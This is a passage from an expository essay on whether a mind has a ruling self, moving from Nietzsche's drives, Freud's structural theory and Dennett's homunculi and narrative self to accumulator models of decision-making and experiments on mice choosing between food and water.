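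Nietzsche calls revenge a drive in one place, an affect in another and the consequence of an affect in a third. His drives include fear, stubbornness, thievery, research and a liking for "gentle sunlight and little talking". Hunger, which commentators often use as their standard example, appears as a drive only once in the published works that Stern surveys, where Nietzsche explains that it is untypical. He says that we can scarcely name our own drives, yet he confidently diagnoses those of Wagner and of whole peoples.

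Nietzsche's answers about deliberation matter most for Ruth, who has resolved not to shout. According to section 129 of *Daybreak*, her resolution is one powerful motive among several, and hidden motives may still defeat it. Stern compares her deliberation to a semi-final whose winner goes on to a final she never sees. In section 109, her reasoning is the tool of a drive, and in section 124, she says "I will" like a man who steps outdoors at dawn and wills the sun to rise. The passage on Spinoza in *The Gay Science* goes further and describes understanding as only a certain behaviour of the drives towards one another.

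These claims don't fit together. If Ruth's resolution has no effects at all, it is hard to see why a drive would need to manipulate it. In section 560 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche also says that we can tend our drives as a gardener tends plants, and he doesn't say there that whoever does the tending is a tool of the drives. He didn't simply change his mind, because most of these positions recur from *Daybreak* to his last books.

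Katsafanas had offered a coherent account two years before Stern's article. He thinks that drives influence reflection without making it powerless, and he sets aside the passages that deny conscious thought any effect, partly because other passages contradict them and partly because the view is implausible. Stern answers that Nietzsche published those passages too, and introduced one with the words "more strictly speaking", which makes it difficult to treat as exaggeration. Sebastian Gardner thinks the conflicting claims belong to different projects, and that Nietzsche as a theorist denies the self powers he needs it to have as a moralist. Stern replies that the theoretical remarks also contradict one another.

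*Drives as Inverted Forms* (2024) defends Nietzsche by arguing that his model corrects Socrates' psychology and is better justified. It interprets Stern as thinking that Socrates explains human behaviour better than Nietzsche does. But Stern uses "Socratic" as a label for the view Nietzsche attacks, that people weigh their options and then do what they think is right. Stern doesn't defend that view, so showing that Nietzsche improves on Socrates doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency.

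Stern's case is strong as a reading of the texts, but it does not count against a contest model that someone else builds from them. He allows such models if their builders admit where they depart from Nietzsche. The builder has to choose among Nietzsche's answers, and the choice affects whether a person can do anything about her own goals. If section 129 is right, Ruth's resolution is one of the forces and may shift the balance. If section 124 is right, her resolution is only a sign of what was going to happen anyway.

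### Inner war as weakness or stimulus

In section 200 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche describes people who have inherited opposed drives and opposed standards of value. He attributes this to mixed ancestry, a racial explanation that the rest of the passage does not depend on. Most such people, he says, are weak and want above all for the war inside them to end, so they imagine happiness as rest and look for it in something like Epicurean philosophy or Christianity. In a few people, the same conflict acts as a further stimulus to life. Their drives are just as powerful and hard to reconcile, but they are also masters at waging war with themselves, which includes controlling and outwitting themselves. His examples are Alcibiades, Caesar, the emperor Frederick II and perhaps Leonardo da Vinci.

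Both types have opposed drives, so they differ in how those drives are organised. In that sense a person achieves a stable direction, and she can do so without making her drives agree. But Nietzsche says that this mastery is partly inherited and partly bred into people, and section 109 leaves nobody outside the drives who could achieve it. Miyasaki reads him as a determinist who thinks the highest types feel free but are not. On that reading, if Ruth's drives settle into a lasting order, she can be glad of it, but she can't take credit for it as if she could freely have chosen otherwise.

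A strong order among the drives also does not guarantee lasting goals. The weak man in section 200 may want peace all his life. Alcibiades, by contrast, commanded forces for Athens, advised Sparta on how to defeat Athens, moved to the court of a Persian governor and then commanded Athenian fleets again. If he had a stable goal, it was something as general as glory, which he could pursue on either side of the same war.

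## Is there a self in charge of the parts? Freud's and Dennett's answers

In Nietzsche's account, nothing outside the drives can keep order among them. Sigmund Freud (1856–1939), the Viennese doctor who founded psychoanalysis, thought one part of the mind tries to keep order, but with little strength of its own and mixed success. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) thought a mind can work without any such part, and that a self is more like a character in a novel than like anything in the brain.

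### Id, ego and super-ego

In *The Ego and the Id*, Freud (1923) divides the mind into the id, the ego and the super-ego. The id is unconscious and contains the passions and repressed wishes. Its German name is *das Es*, "the it", which Freud traces to Nietzsche in *The Anatomy of the Mental Personality* (1932).

In Freud's account, the id has "no organisation and no unified will". Contradictory impulses coexist in it without cancelling out, so a man's id can contain both love for his brother and a wish that his brother were dead. (By Plato's principle about opposites, the id would need parts of its own.) The id also has no sense of time. Freud calls its impulses "virtually immortal", because one that a person repressed in childhood may be just as strong forty years later.

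The ego is the part of the id that has been changed by contact with the outside world. It perceives, remembers, checks what is real, and controls the body's movements. It also makes the person think before acting on a desire, which gives her time to find a safer way to get what she wants. Unlike the id, the ego tends to combine its contents into a coherent whole. But part of the ego is unconscious too, so a conflict between ego and id is not simply a conflict between conscious and unconscious thoughts.

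The super-ego develops inside the ego in childhood. In Freud's simplest version, a small boy wants his mother to himself and sees his father as a rival. He gives up the desire and makes himself more like his father, whose prohibitions become the boy's conscience. From then on, the super-ego holds the ego to standards and punishes it with guilt when it falls short. Freud noticed that the more a man restrains his aggression towards other people, the harsher his conscience becomes. He inferred that the restrained aggression turns against the man himself.

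### A rider with borrowed strength

Freud compares the ego to a rider on a horse much stronger than he is, except that the rider uses his own strength while the ego has to borrow its strength from the id. To stay in the saddle, a rider must often go where the horse is going, and the ego likewise often carries out the id's will as if it were its own.

One way the ego borrows energy is through identification. When someone loses a person she loves, her ego may take on some of that person's features and offer itself to the id as a substitute. Freud imagines it saying, "Look, you can love me too". Some of the energy that went into loving the lost person then goes to the ego. Freud concludes that a person's character is partly formed by the loves she has given up, so a bereavement may permanently change what she cares about. His talk of energy, like Spinoza's talk of the power of acting, suggests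 a common scale for comparing the forces in a mind, but neither has a unit for it.

In Freud's account, the ego has to serve three masters: the id, the super-ego and the external world. Their demands often conflict, and Freud matches each with a kind of anxiety. A person may fear the strength of her passions, the reproaches of her conscience or a real danger outside. Freud also likens the ego to a constitutional monarch. No law can pass without the monarch's consent, but he hesitates for a long time before vetoing anything parliament proposes.

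This makes the ego a mediator rather than a ruler. It can delay or refuse an action, and it looks for arrangements that all three masters will tolerate. However, Freud thinks it is not neutral, because it wants the id and the super-ego to love it. He compares it to a politician who sees the truth but lies to stay popular.

For Freud, the parts do not even share the aim of survival, whereas Spinoza thought that everything in a mind strives to persevere. In his late work *An Outline of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud says that the id expresses the true purpose of a person's life, which is to satisfy innate needs, but that it does not aim to stay alive. Avoiding danger is the ego's job. The super-ego can work against this, and Freud thinks that in melancholia, a severe form of depression, it often drives a person to her death.

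### From a wish to a symptom

Suppose Emil, who is forty, lives in Vienna with his widowed father. He loves his father, but he also turned down a good job in Trieste because of the old man's bad chest. One winter Emil starts getting out of bed to check that the gas tap outside his father's room is off. By spring he is checking the tap, which squeaks, eleven times a night.

On Freud's account of obsessional neurosis, Emil's trouble begins with a wish in his id that his father were dead. Emil also loves his father, and neither feeling removes the other. His ego represses the wish, keeping it out of consciousness and trying to stop it from affecting what he does. If a friend asked, Emil would sincerely deny ever having had such a thought. But the wish keeps its energy and goes on pressing for release, so the ego has to keep resisting it.

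Meanwhile, Emil's super-ego punishes him as if he had chosen the wish. Freud says the super-ego in these cases knows more about the id than the ego does. Emil feels terribly guilty but protests that he has done nothing wrong, and as far as he can tell, he is right. He cannot answer the accusation because he does not know what it is, but he can take precautions.

Checking the tap is one of these precautions. It protects Emil's father from the gas, which eases Emil's guilt, but it also wakes him eleven times a night, which partly satisfies the hostile wish. Freud regarded neurotic symptoms as compromises between a repressed wish and the forces that repress it. They are hard to give up because they serve both sides. He said that obsessional patients torment themselves without end, and eventually torment the person they love as well.

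For Emil as a whole, this is a bad compromise. If he could weigh all his wishes and scruples together, he might do best to take the job in Trieste and pay for a nurse. But he can't weigh his resentment against his love while he doesn't know he is resentful. The compromise may also last for decades, since repressed wishes don't weaken with age. Freud thought analysis could help by making the wish conscious, so that Emil could recognise it as part of his past. He described the aim as "Where id was, there shall ego be", and compared the work to draining the Zuider Zee.

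Few research psychologists now use the id, ego and super-ego as a working theory, although some therapists still draw on Freud's ideas. The theory is hard to test. Freud claims that it is irrefutable because analysts can remove a patient's resistance and make the repressed idea conscious. But if Emil accepts that he wished his father dead, he may have got the idea from his analyst. If he rejects it, Freud can explain that too. He says of slips of the tongue that a speaker who recognises the hidden intention had it unconsciously for a time, while one who rejects it as foreign had it unconsciously all along.

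Psychologists do accept that people respond to things they are not aware of. Dennett (2000), in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, describes an experiment by Debner and Jacoby in which people saw a word flashed briefly, then had to complete its first few letters to make a different word. After "market", for example, they might see "mar" and correctly answer "marble". People could follow the instruction when they had noticed the flashed word. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, they tended to choose the word they were supposed to avoid. This is good evidence for unconscious influence, but not for repression, because nobody had a motive for hiding the word from themselves.

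### Must a censor know what it hides?

Freud observed that when patients come close to a repressed idea, their thoughts stop or wander, and they do not notice that they are resisting. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), asks who is doing the resisting. It cannot be the conscious Emil, who does not know how close the analyst has come, or the repressed wish, which is trying to reach consciousness. That leaves the censor, Freud's name for whatever decides which thoughts may become conscious.

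The censor lets through Emil's worries about the gas but stops his wish to be rid of his father. To do this, it has to recognise the wish and know to stop it, so the censor knows the truth and hides it. Freud's theory was supposed to explain how a person can hide something from himself, but Sartre thinks it only moves the puzzle from Emil to a part of Emil.

Freud could agree that the censor recognises the wish. By 1923 he had placed the resistance in an unconscious part of the ego, which can respond to an idea without Emil being aware of it. Sartre finds this contradictory because he believes that anything that knows must be aware that it knows, but Freud rejects that belief. Freud has more difficulty answering the complaint that his explanation is empty. If a small person inside Emil deceives the large one, we have explained one deceiver with another.

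The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), offers a way to divide the mind into parts without treating each part as a small person. He starts with a case involving two people. Suppose I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there, and you come in to look at it. My desire caused you to come, but it wasn't your reason for coming, since you may not have known about it. This isn't odd, because my desire and your reasons were in different minds.

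Davidson thinks irrationality occurs when something similar happens inside one person. One mental state causes another without being a reason for it. Emil's desire to think well of himself, for example, may cause him to believe that he has never resented his father, although the desire is no evidence that the belief is true. To explain this, Davidson divides the mind into partly independent structures. Within each, beliefs and desires support one another in the ordinary way. The boundary between two structures lies where a state in one affects a state in the other without being a reason for it. The structures can share most of their beliefs, and none has to be an agent.

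On this account, nobody inside Emil has to lie. But the account doesn't explain why his resistance increases as the analyst approaches the truth. Whatever produces the resistance must respond to what Emil's thoughts mean, and it isn't obvious how anything could do that without being a little person itself.

### The little man and the committee

Dennett faced this problem in a more general form. We might explain how Emil sees the tap by saying that someone inside his head looks at the images from his eyes and sends orders to his hand. Philosophers call this inner person a homunculus, Latin for "little man". But we would then have to explain how the homunculus sees the images and decides what to do about them. If he needs a still smaller man inside his head, the same problem arises again, without end.

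In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) recalls the solution he gave in *Brainstorms* (1978), which he took from the AI programming of the time. Suppose a programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English. She divides the job among several subsystems, such as one that remembers and another that evaluates. Each is a kind of homunculus, but it has a narrower task than the whole system and needs less intelligence. She keeps dividing the subsystems into simpler ones until each homunculus only has to add two numbers or pick the larger of them, and can be "replaced by a machine". The series therefore ends, and the parts at the bottom understand no English.

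We could break up Freud's censor in the same way. One part might compare Emil's thoughts with a stored pattern, another might raise a stronger alarm the closer the match, and a third might move his attention elsewhere. Resistance would then increase as the analyst got closer, even though no part of Emil knew what he was hiding. This shows that a censor need not be the knowing deceiver that Sartre describes, though it doesn't show that anybody has one.

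Thirty years later, Dennett still thought this argument basically right, but he regretted calling the homunculi a committee because the word suggested an efficient bureaucracy with clear lines of reporting. That description fits a conventional computer, where every circuit gets all the power it needs and a scheduler decides which process runs next. Dennett came to believe that brains are different. Most cells in the body may do their jobs like worker ants, but neurons have to compete for the energy and raw materials they need to live. Those that succeed connect well and contribute to the more influential patterns of activity in the brain.

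Dennett presents this as a change of mind and cites no experiment to support it. Neuroscientists have more exact models of how competing signals produce a single action. Even if Dennett is right about neurons, they are not drives. A cell that competes for fuel has no preference about whether Emil gets out of bed. But competition among cells may help explain why patterns of activity in a brain have to compete for influence, with no scheduler that assigns it.

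### Influence without a king

Dennett's favourite precedent for a mind without a ruler is Pandemonium, a program for recognising patterns such as handwritten letters, which the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge described in 1959. Simple processes that Selfridge called demons look for features such as a curve or a crossbar. Other demons each represent one letter, and shout more loudly the more of that letter's features the first demons find. A final demon picks the loudest. It isn't in charge of the others, because it only compares volumes, which takes about as much intelligence as picking the larger of two numbers.

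John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", suggested at the time that a mind might work like this, with unconscious thought going on inside each demon and conscious thought being what the demons shout for one another to hear. Dennett used a similar idea in his Multiple Drafts model, set out in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He wanted to replace the idea of what he called the Cartesian Theatre, an imaginary place in the brain where everything comes together for an audience to watch. According to Dennett, many processes interpret and revise information at the same time, like editors working on several drafts of one article, and no draft becomes the conscious one by arriving at a special place.

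Dennett later described consciousness as "fame in the brain". Suppose that at two in the morning, Emil's brain registers a draught, an itch and the possibility that the gas is on. Each has some small effect, but the thought of the gas also reminds him of a poisoning he read about in the newspaper, and then gets him out of bed. On Dennett's view, having these widespread effects is what makes the thought conscious; it doesn't become conscious first and then have them.

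To illustrate this, Dennett imagines a first-time novelist named Jim, whose picture is due to appear on the cover of *Time* the next day. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and people talk about nothing else for a month. Jim has everything that normally makes someone famous, but he isn't famous, because fame consists in the attention he never gets. Dennett thinks it is as confused to suppose that something could be conscious for a few milliseconds with none of the usual consequences as it would be to call Jim famous.

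But fame requires an audience of conscious people, and a brain with such an audience would contain homunculi again. Dennett therefore prefers the word "clout". The process with the most clout controls the body until one with more clout displaces it, and no king decides between them. In *Competing for Consciousness*, Calvin (1998) similarly proposes that a person's attention shifts when one train of thought beats another, without anyone inside directing the shift.

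Dennett adds that each winner affects the contests that follow, so the process is more than a rule that the strongest wins. Once Emil is thinking about the gas, every hiss from the pipes seems important and his itch has little chance of getting his attention. A run of related winners can form what Dennett calls an Executive, a political coalition rather than a place in the brain. So something can be in charge of Emil for a while, but nothing is in charge permanently. If the coalition that sends him to the tap breaks up once he is back in bed, another may lead him to resolve never to go again.

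### The self as a centre of narrative gravity

Even so, Emil says "I" and seems to be referring to something. Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares the self to a chair's centre of gravity. The centre of gravity has no mass or colour, and anyone who took the chair apart to look for it would have misunderstood what it is. But it helps you predict whether the chair will fall when you tilt it, which depends on whether the centre of gravity is still above the base. Dennett thinks a self is an abstraction of this kind, which people use to make sense of one another and themselves.

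Dennett argues that such a self does not need another self to create it. He imagines a machine that writes novels without being conscious, and whose first novel begins "Call me Gilbert". He then gives the machine wheels and a camera. If someone hits it with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon suffers the same blow in the story. If someone shuts the machine in a cupboard, it calls for help, and after its rescue it sends a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". Gilbert is still a fictional character, but his story now matches the robot's life, and you can use it to predict what the robot will do. Dennett thinks brains produce selves in much the same way.

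The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients gave Dennett a reason to believe that a mind needs such a story. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains. When a patient feels a pencil in a bag with his left hand, the right half of his brain gets the information, but the left half normally controls speech. Some patients got around this by pressing the pencil's point into their palm. Pain signals reach both halves, so the left half could start guessing, and the right half could signal with a smile when a guess was correct.

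These patients usually seem as unified as anyone else. Gazzaniga suspects that everyone has a talent for cooperation among partly separate systems, and that the operation reveals this talent rather than creating it. Dennett agrees, and concludes that "we are not the captains of our ships". In his view, our component systems give our behavior a modest unity, and we then tell a story that makes us seem more unified than we are. The split-brain cases show that separated systems can cooperate without the usual channel between them, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of us, whose connections are intact.

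A fictional character also differs from a real object in having gaps. Conan Doyle never said whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, so the question has no answer, whereas Aristotle either had one there or didn't. Dennett thinks that selves have similar gaps, which people can fill later. If someone asks Emil whether he would have taken the job had his father been healthy, there may be no answer to find. He may settle the matter by deciding what to say, just as John Updike could have settled questions about Rabbit Angstrom's youth by writing another novel about him.

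### Has Dennett explained the subject away?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a persistent critic of Dennett, accepted that there might be a community of computers in his head, but wrote that in that case "there had also better be somebody who is in charge", and that it had better be him. Another critic, Voorhees, complained that in Dennett's theory "the clothes have no Emperor". Sedivy calls *Consciousness Explained* avowedly destructive, because it aims to show that we did not see what we thought we saw on the mind's stage.

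Dennett replies that any successful theory will seem to leave the subject out. A theory that still contains someone who watches the winning thoughts and decides what to do about them hasn't yet explained watching or deciding. Once a theory divides all of that work among parts that do not know what they are doing, an inner subject has nothing left to do. Critics then think the subject is missing, although the theory has explained everything the subject was supposed to do. He also denies that the self is an illusion. In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) compares it to the Equator and to dollars, which are not mistakes even though they are not made of any special material.

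Dennett's reply is a good answer to Fodor. If a boss inside Fodor's head made his decisions, the boss would be in charge instead of Fodor, and we would still have to explain how the boss made them. It is better for Fodor if the whole of him is in charge. The reply is less likely to satisfy someone who thinks that experience involves more than its effects, because Dennett's account of fame denies this. But one could reject his account of experience and still accept that no inner ruler settles conflicts among the parts.

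### Whose goals are the person's?

Suppose we want to know whether Emil wants to look after his father. Freud's *Outline* locates the true purpose of his life in the id, but the id contains both love and murderous wishes. If we ask instead which process currently has the most clout, the answer will change during the night, and Emil will have no goals that outlast a coalition.

If we asked Emil instead, he would describe himself as a devoted son, and he may keep saying so for thirty years. A story that stable might reveal stable goals, but it may not be true. Dennett himself says that people tell and retell their life stories with little regard for the truth, and Emil could have oiled the tap but didn't.

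Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, argues that Dennett's comparison is good but that Dennett only partly uses it. He proposes that the self is a centre of psychological rather than narrative gravity. If Emil's whole psychology determines where the centre is, his resentment counts even though he never mentions it, and his goals do not depend on how well he tells a story.

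Neither version guarantees that Emil has one set of goals. A chair always has exactly one centre of gravity because we can average the positions of its parts, but we can't average a wish that a man should live with a wish that he should die. Dennett accepts that the best interpretation of a person sometimes has two characters, as when a patient's behaviour makes much better sense as the work of two personalities. In *The Self*, Minsky (2005) thinks that ordinary people also switch among many models of themselves, such as a business self and a social self, and that their decisions depend partly on which model is active.

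Dennett's test for whether to treat something as an agent is how well doing so helps us predict what it does. This test may not settle whether Emil is one agent or two. A doctor might predict what he does at night well by treating him as one man with a compulsion. Emil's father, who hears the tap squeak at two and gets breakfast in bed at eight, might predict equally well by supposing he has two sons. On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

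## What decides which drive wins in an animal?

Dennett held that the process with the most clout controls the body until another displaces it. This explains little unless we can say where clout comes from and how one process displaces another. Neuroscientists have equations for both and have tested them on simpler conflicts than Emil's, such as whether a monkey looks left or right and whether a mouse eats or drinks.

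### How accumulators compete

Suppose a monkey watches dots on a screen. Most move at random but some drift left, and the monkey has to look in the direction of the drift. The signals from its motion-sensitive neurons are too noisy to trust at any one instant, so its brain needs to collect evidence over time. In *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001), the psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed a model of how it might do so, called the leaky competing accumulator. An accumulator is a group of neurons whose activity rises as evidence for one action comes in. The monkey has one for looking left and another for looking right.

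Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, use a simplified version of the model:

*dy*₁ = (*I*₁ − *k y*₁ − *w y*₂) *dt* + *c dW*₁

*dy*₂ = (*I*₂ − *k y*₂ − *w y*₁) *dt* + *c dW*₂

- *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the activities of the left and right accumulators. Both start at 0, their resting level.
- *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the average strengths of the support coming in for each action.
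- *k* is the leak. Each accumulator loses activity in proportion to how much it has.
- *w* is the inhibition. Each accumulator reduces the other's activity in proportion to its own.
- *dt* is a very short interval of time, and *dy*₁ and *dy*₂ are the changes in activity during it.
- *c dW*₁ and *c dW*₂ are random noise, and *c* sets its size.

The monkey looks left if *y*₁ reaches a threshold *Z* first, and right if *y*₂ does.

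For example, suppose the support is 6 for left and 4 for right, leak and inhibition are both 5, the threshold is 1, and there is no noise.

| Seconds | Left accumulator | Right accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both accumulators rise at first, because neither is active enough to hold the other back. Then inhibition from the left one outweighs the support for the right one, which falls back to zero as the left one reaches the threshold. The model doesn't need a separate part to compare the two totals.

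Recordings from monkeys doing this task look much like the table. Bogacz and colleagues describe work by Shadlen and Newsome on neurons that help control eye movements. When the dots appear, activity rises in the neurons for both directions, but on average it rises faster in the neurons for the correct direction. The moment this activity reaches a fixed level predicts when the monkey responds.

Mutual inhibition also occurs in much smaller brains. A fruit-fly larva that feels a puff of air may hunch up or swing its head. According to *Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions*, neurons that inhibit one another drive these competing actions. Slight changes in feeding conditions make a neuron that promotes hunching less active and one that prevents it more active, so the larva hunches less and swings its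 head more. A need for food can therefore help decide between actions unrelated to eating.

### When a contest makes the best choice

Bogacz and colleagues compare the accumulators with the best procedure for choosing between two answers, which is to keep a running total of the difference between the evidence for each and stop when the total is far enough from zero. Statisticians proved in the 1940s that no other procedure with the same error rate is faster on average. The continuous form of this procedure is the drift diffusion model.

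To see how the contest relates to it, we can subtract the second equation from the first:

*d*(*y*₁ − *y*₂) = [(*I*₁ − *I*₂) + (*w* − *k*)(*y*₁ − *y*₂)] *dt* + noise

If inhibition equals leak, *w* − *k* is zero and the middle term disappears. The difference between the accumulators then adds up the difference in the evidence, as in the best procedure. Their combined activity settles towards (*I*₁ + *I*₂)/(*k* + *w*). If leak and inhibition are both strong compared with the noise, it settles quickly and stays close to that level, so an accumulator can reach the threshold only by getting far enough ahead of the other. The contest then closely approximates the best procedure.

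Without this balance, the monkey chooses less well. If leak is stronger than inhibition, early evidence fades and recent evidence counts for too much. If inhibition is stronger, a small early lead grows by itself, so the monkey decides faster but is more likely to be wrong. With no leak or inhibition, the accumulators race, and the first to reach the threshold wins even if the other is just behind. Bogacz and colleagues show that this race doesn't reduce to the drift diffusion model and isn't optimal, so a contest can work better when the contestants interfere with each other.

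Even the best procedure has to trade speed against accuracy. In the drift diffusion model, the chance of an error is 1/(1 + e^(2*Az*/*c*²)), where *A* is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, *z* is the threshold and *c* is again the size of the noise. If *A* and *c* are both 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 reduces the error rate from about 12% to 2%, but makes the average decision take about two and a half times as long.

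A mind without a ruler can therefore choose as well as one with an ideal judge inside it, at least on questions like this. The dots really are drifting one way, and both accumulators collect evidence about which way it is. Hunger and thirst, however, are not rival answers to a factual question. If *I*₁ is the strength of an animal's hunger and *I*₂ the strength of its thirst, the same mathematics shows only that the contest is good at finding the larger number, not that the numbers measure the two needs correctly. Tripling *I*₂ could reverse the outcome, just as tripling the tired part's scores changed Mara's holiday. Bogacz and colleagues also consider choices in which one answer earns a larger reward than the other, but they still treat reward as a single quantity. In their own experiment it was one cent for each correct choice.

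### A mouse between food and water

Aristotle wondered whether someone equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay stuck between them. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Spinoza accepted that a man in this position would die of hunger and thirst (note to II P49). Richman, Ticea and colleagues put mice in nearly the same position in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023).

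The researchers limited each mouse's food and water, held its head still and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. One delivered water and the other a liquid vanilla food. They salted the food so that it would do little to relieve thirst and mice would refuse it when they weren't hungry. Each trial began with a random wait, followed by an odour. On about two-thirds of trials, the odour meant that the mouse could have a drop from either spout, and its first lick determined which. On the rest, a different odour meant that it could have neither. Each session lasted hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough of both food and water. The main results come from 22 sessions with 15 mice.

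The mice kept to one spout for a run of choices and then suddenly switched. If one need had strict priority, a mouse would instead satisfy that need completely before turning to the other. If the greater need always won, the mouse would work on that need until the two were equal, then alternate regularly. The mice also didn't choose at random.

To measure a mouse's thirst at any moment, the researchers counted how many more drops of water it would take before the session ended and divided by the total that a hungry and thirsty mouse typically took. They measured hunger the same way. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. Even when the other need was greater, they generally repeated it more than 80% of the time. The lengths of these runs of repeated choices fit a process in which each choice has about a 6% chance of being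 the last in its run, however long the run has lasted, so the average run is about 16 choices.

A mouse was still more likely to choose water the greater its thirst was relative to its hunger, but its last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. How much it had consumed during a run did not predict the length of the next run. A longer wait between choices made a switch more likely, even when the needs were balanced.

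Mice that could move freely in a chamber also went for one reward repeatedly before switching, so holding the mice's heads still did not produce this pattern. The lever for each reward was diagonally opposite the port that delivered it. A mouse that wanted several drops of water in a row had to keep running back and forth, passing the middle of the chamber each time.

The researchers then produced thirst artificially by using ten-second bursts of laser light to activate neurons that normally respond when the blood becomes too concentrated. Mice that had eaten and drunk their fill had been ignoring the odour, but during some bursts they started to choose water. Hungry mice that were not thirsty sometimes switched from food to water. In both cases, the mice kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. But an identical burst sometimes had no visible effect on the same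 mouse. Each test used only two mice, so the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of how often it occurs.

### Why the mouse switches

While seven of the mice made their choices, Richman and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons at a time across many brain regions. About a fifth of the neurons carried information about the next choice during the one second before the odour, when the mouse could not know whether a reward was coming. The researchers could predict the choice well from these signals combined, except just before a switch, when the prediction became unreliable.

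They explain this with a picture from physics. The mouse's goal at any moment is like a ball on an uneven surface with three hollows: one for food, one for water and one for everything else. Hunger deepens the food hollow and thirst deepens the water hollow, while eating or drinking makes the matching hollow shallower. Random jolts keep the ball moving, and occasionally they carry it over the ridge into another hollow. At each small step of time *dt*, the ball's position *x* changes by

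−*g* × slope × *dt* + *n* × √*dt* × random jolt

where *g* sets how strongly the surface pulls the ball downhill and *n* sets the size of the jolts. When the odour arrives, the mouse goes for whichever reward matches the ball's position. In the researchers' words, "the donkey's mind is made up before it is given a choice". If the ball happens to be on the ridge between food and water, the next jolt will push it one way or the other.

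The jolts only cause mistakes and delays in the monkey's task, but they are useful to the mouse. If they were too small, it would stay at one spout long after its other need had become urgent. In the researchers' simulations, very small jolts left the ball stuck in one hollow, while very large ones made it wander between hollows too often for the simulated mouse to keep to a goal. They speculate that getting stuck might resemble the repetitive behaviour of some autistic people, and wandering the disorganised behaviour seen in schizophrenia, but they have no human data to support this.

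After the researchers fitted the model to the mice's choices, it reproduced features of the brain recordings, including the loss of predictability before a switch. The match with the laser experiments is less impressive, because they made *g* 3.3 times as large to get the closest fit. A model in which an outside push causes every switch fitted the recordings less well. However, they recorded from only a small fraction of the brain, so what looks like a random jolt could have a cause somewhere else in it. They also acknowledge that the two models become harder to tell apart if the pushes vary in strength.

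The experiment gives some support to Dennett's claim that nobody inside settles the contest. No brain region stood out as controlling switching when needs are balanced, and the model works without a controller. The experiment also shows that a mind can seem erratic in the short run but sensible over a longer period. A mouse that is equally hungry and thirsty may choose food and then water ten minutes later, but by the end of the session it has satisfied both needs.

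### Do needs share a common currency?

On the common-currency view, the brain values food, water, warmth and safety on a single scale, then picks the option with the highest value. If this is right, the activity of some neurons should reflect how much an animal wants an option, whatever the option is. The animal's trade-offs should also be consistent. If it treats one drop of food as worth two drops of water, and two drops of water as worth a minute of warmth, it should treat one drop of food as worth a minute of warmth.

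Brain-imaging studies offer some support, because activity in parts of the human prefrontal cortex tends to rise with how much people value quite different rewards, such as snacks and money. But this activity may reflect something else that rises with value, such as attention.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, who build artificial agents with several needs, doubt that brains must use a common currency to compare needs (*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, 2022). They cite Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). An animal might instead learn directly what to do in each situation, without working out what anything is worth. If so, its trade-offs should vary with its habits and with what it has just been doing, and apparent value signals in its brain should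 turn out to be signals of something else.

The hungry and thirsty mice fit this second prediction better than the simplest form of the first. If a mouse compared the values of food and water again on each trial, its current needs should predict its choice better than its last choice does. A defender of the common currency could reply that the mouse's comparison includes a penalty for switching. This is possible, but the spouts were equally easy to reach, so the penalty would have to arise in the mouse's brain. The defender would also need to measure the penalty separately, because otherwise it could explain any number of repeated choices.

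Research on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, fits the common-currency view better. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that neurons active during hunger amplify the dopamine response to food and suppress the response to other rewards. They do this indirectly, by reducing the inhibition of dopamine neurons. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* describes a related effect with tones that mice had learned to associate with food or water. If dopamine responses were the common currency, hunger would raise the value of food relative to other rewards. But the second experiment tested mice when they were either hungry or thirsty, never both, so it can't show how the two needs compete. Neither result establishes that an animal chooses by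 comparing dopamine responses.

Needs may also affect each other before the brain compares any options. *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors* reports that activating one group of neurons in flies made them search more for water and eat less. Danger often takes priority over other needs, but not always. *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* notes that many species will put up with pain or threat to get food, especially when food is scarce. A brain could do this by weighing hunger against risk on one scale or, more simply, by having severe hunger weaken the response to danger.

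Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle the dispute. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, studied 25 people walking through a virtual room while following a path, collecting targets and avoiding obstacles, in various combinations. In their model, each object has a value of *r* × γ^*d*, where *r* is its reward, *d* is its distance and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the value shrinks with distance. If γ is 0.8, a target with a reward of 10 that is three steps away has a value of 5.1, and an obstacle with a reward of −8 that is one step away has a value of −6.4. A step that would leave the walker at these distances from both therefore scores −1.3 overall. The researchers estimated *r* and γ from people's routes, and could then predict the routes accurately. People therefore walk as if they were adding up their goals on one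 scale, but the experiment didn't measure brain activity, so it leaves open whether anything in their brains does the adding.

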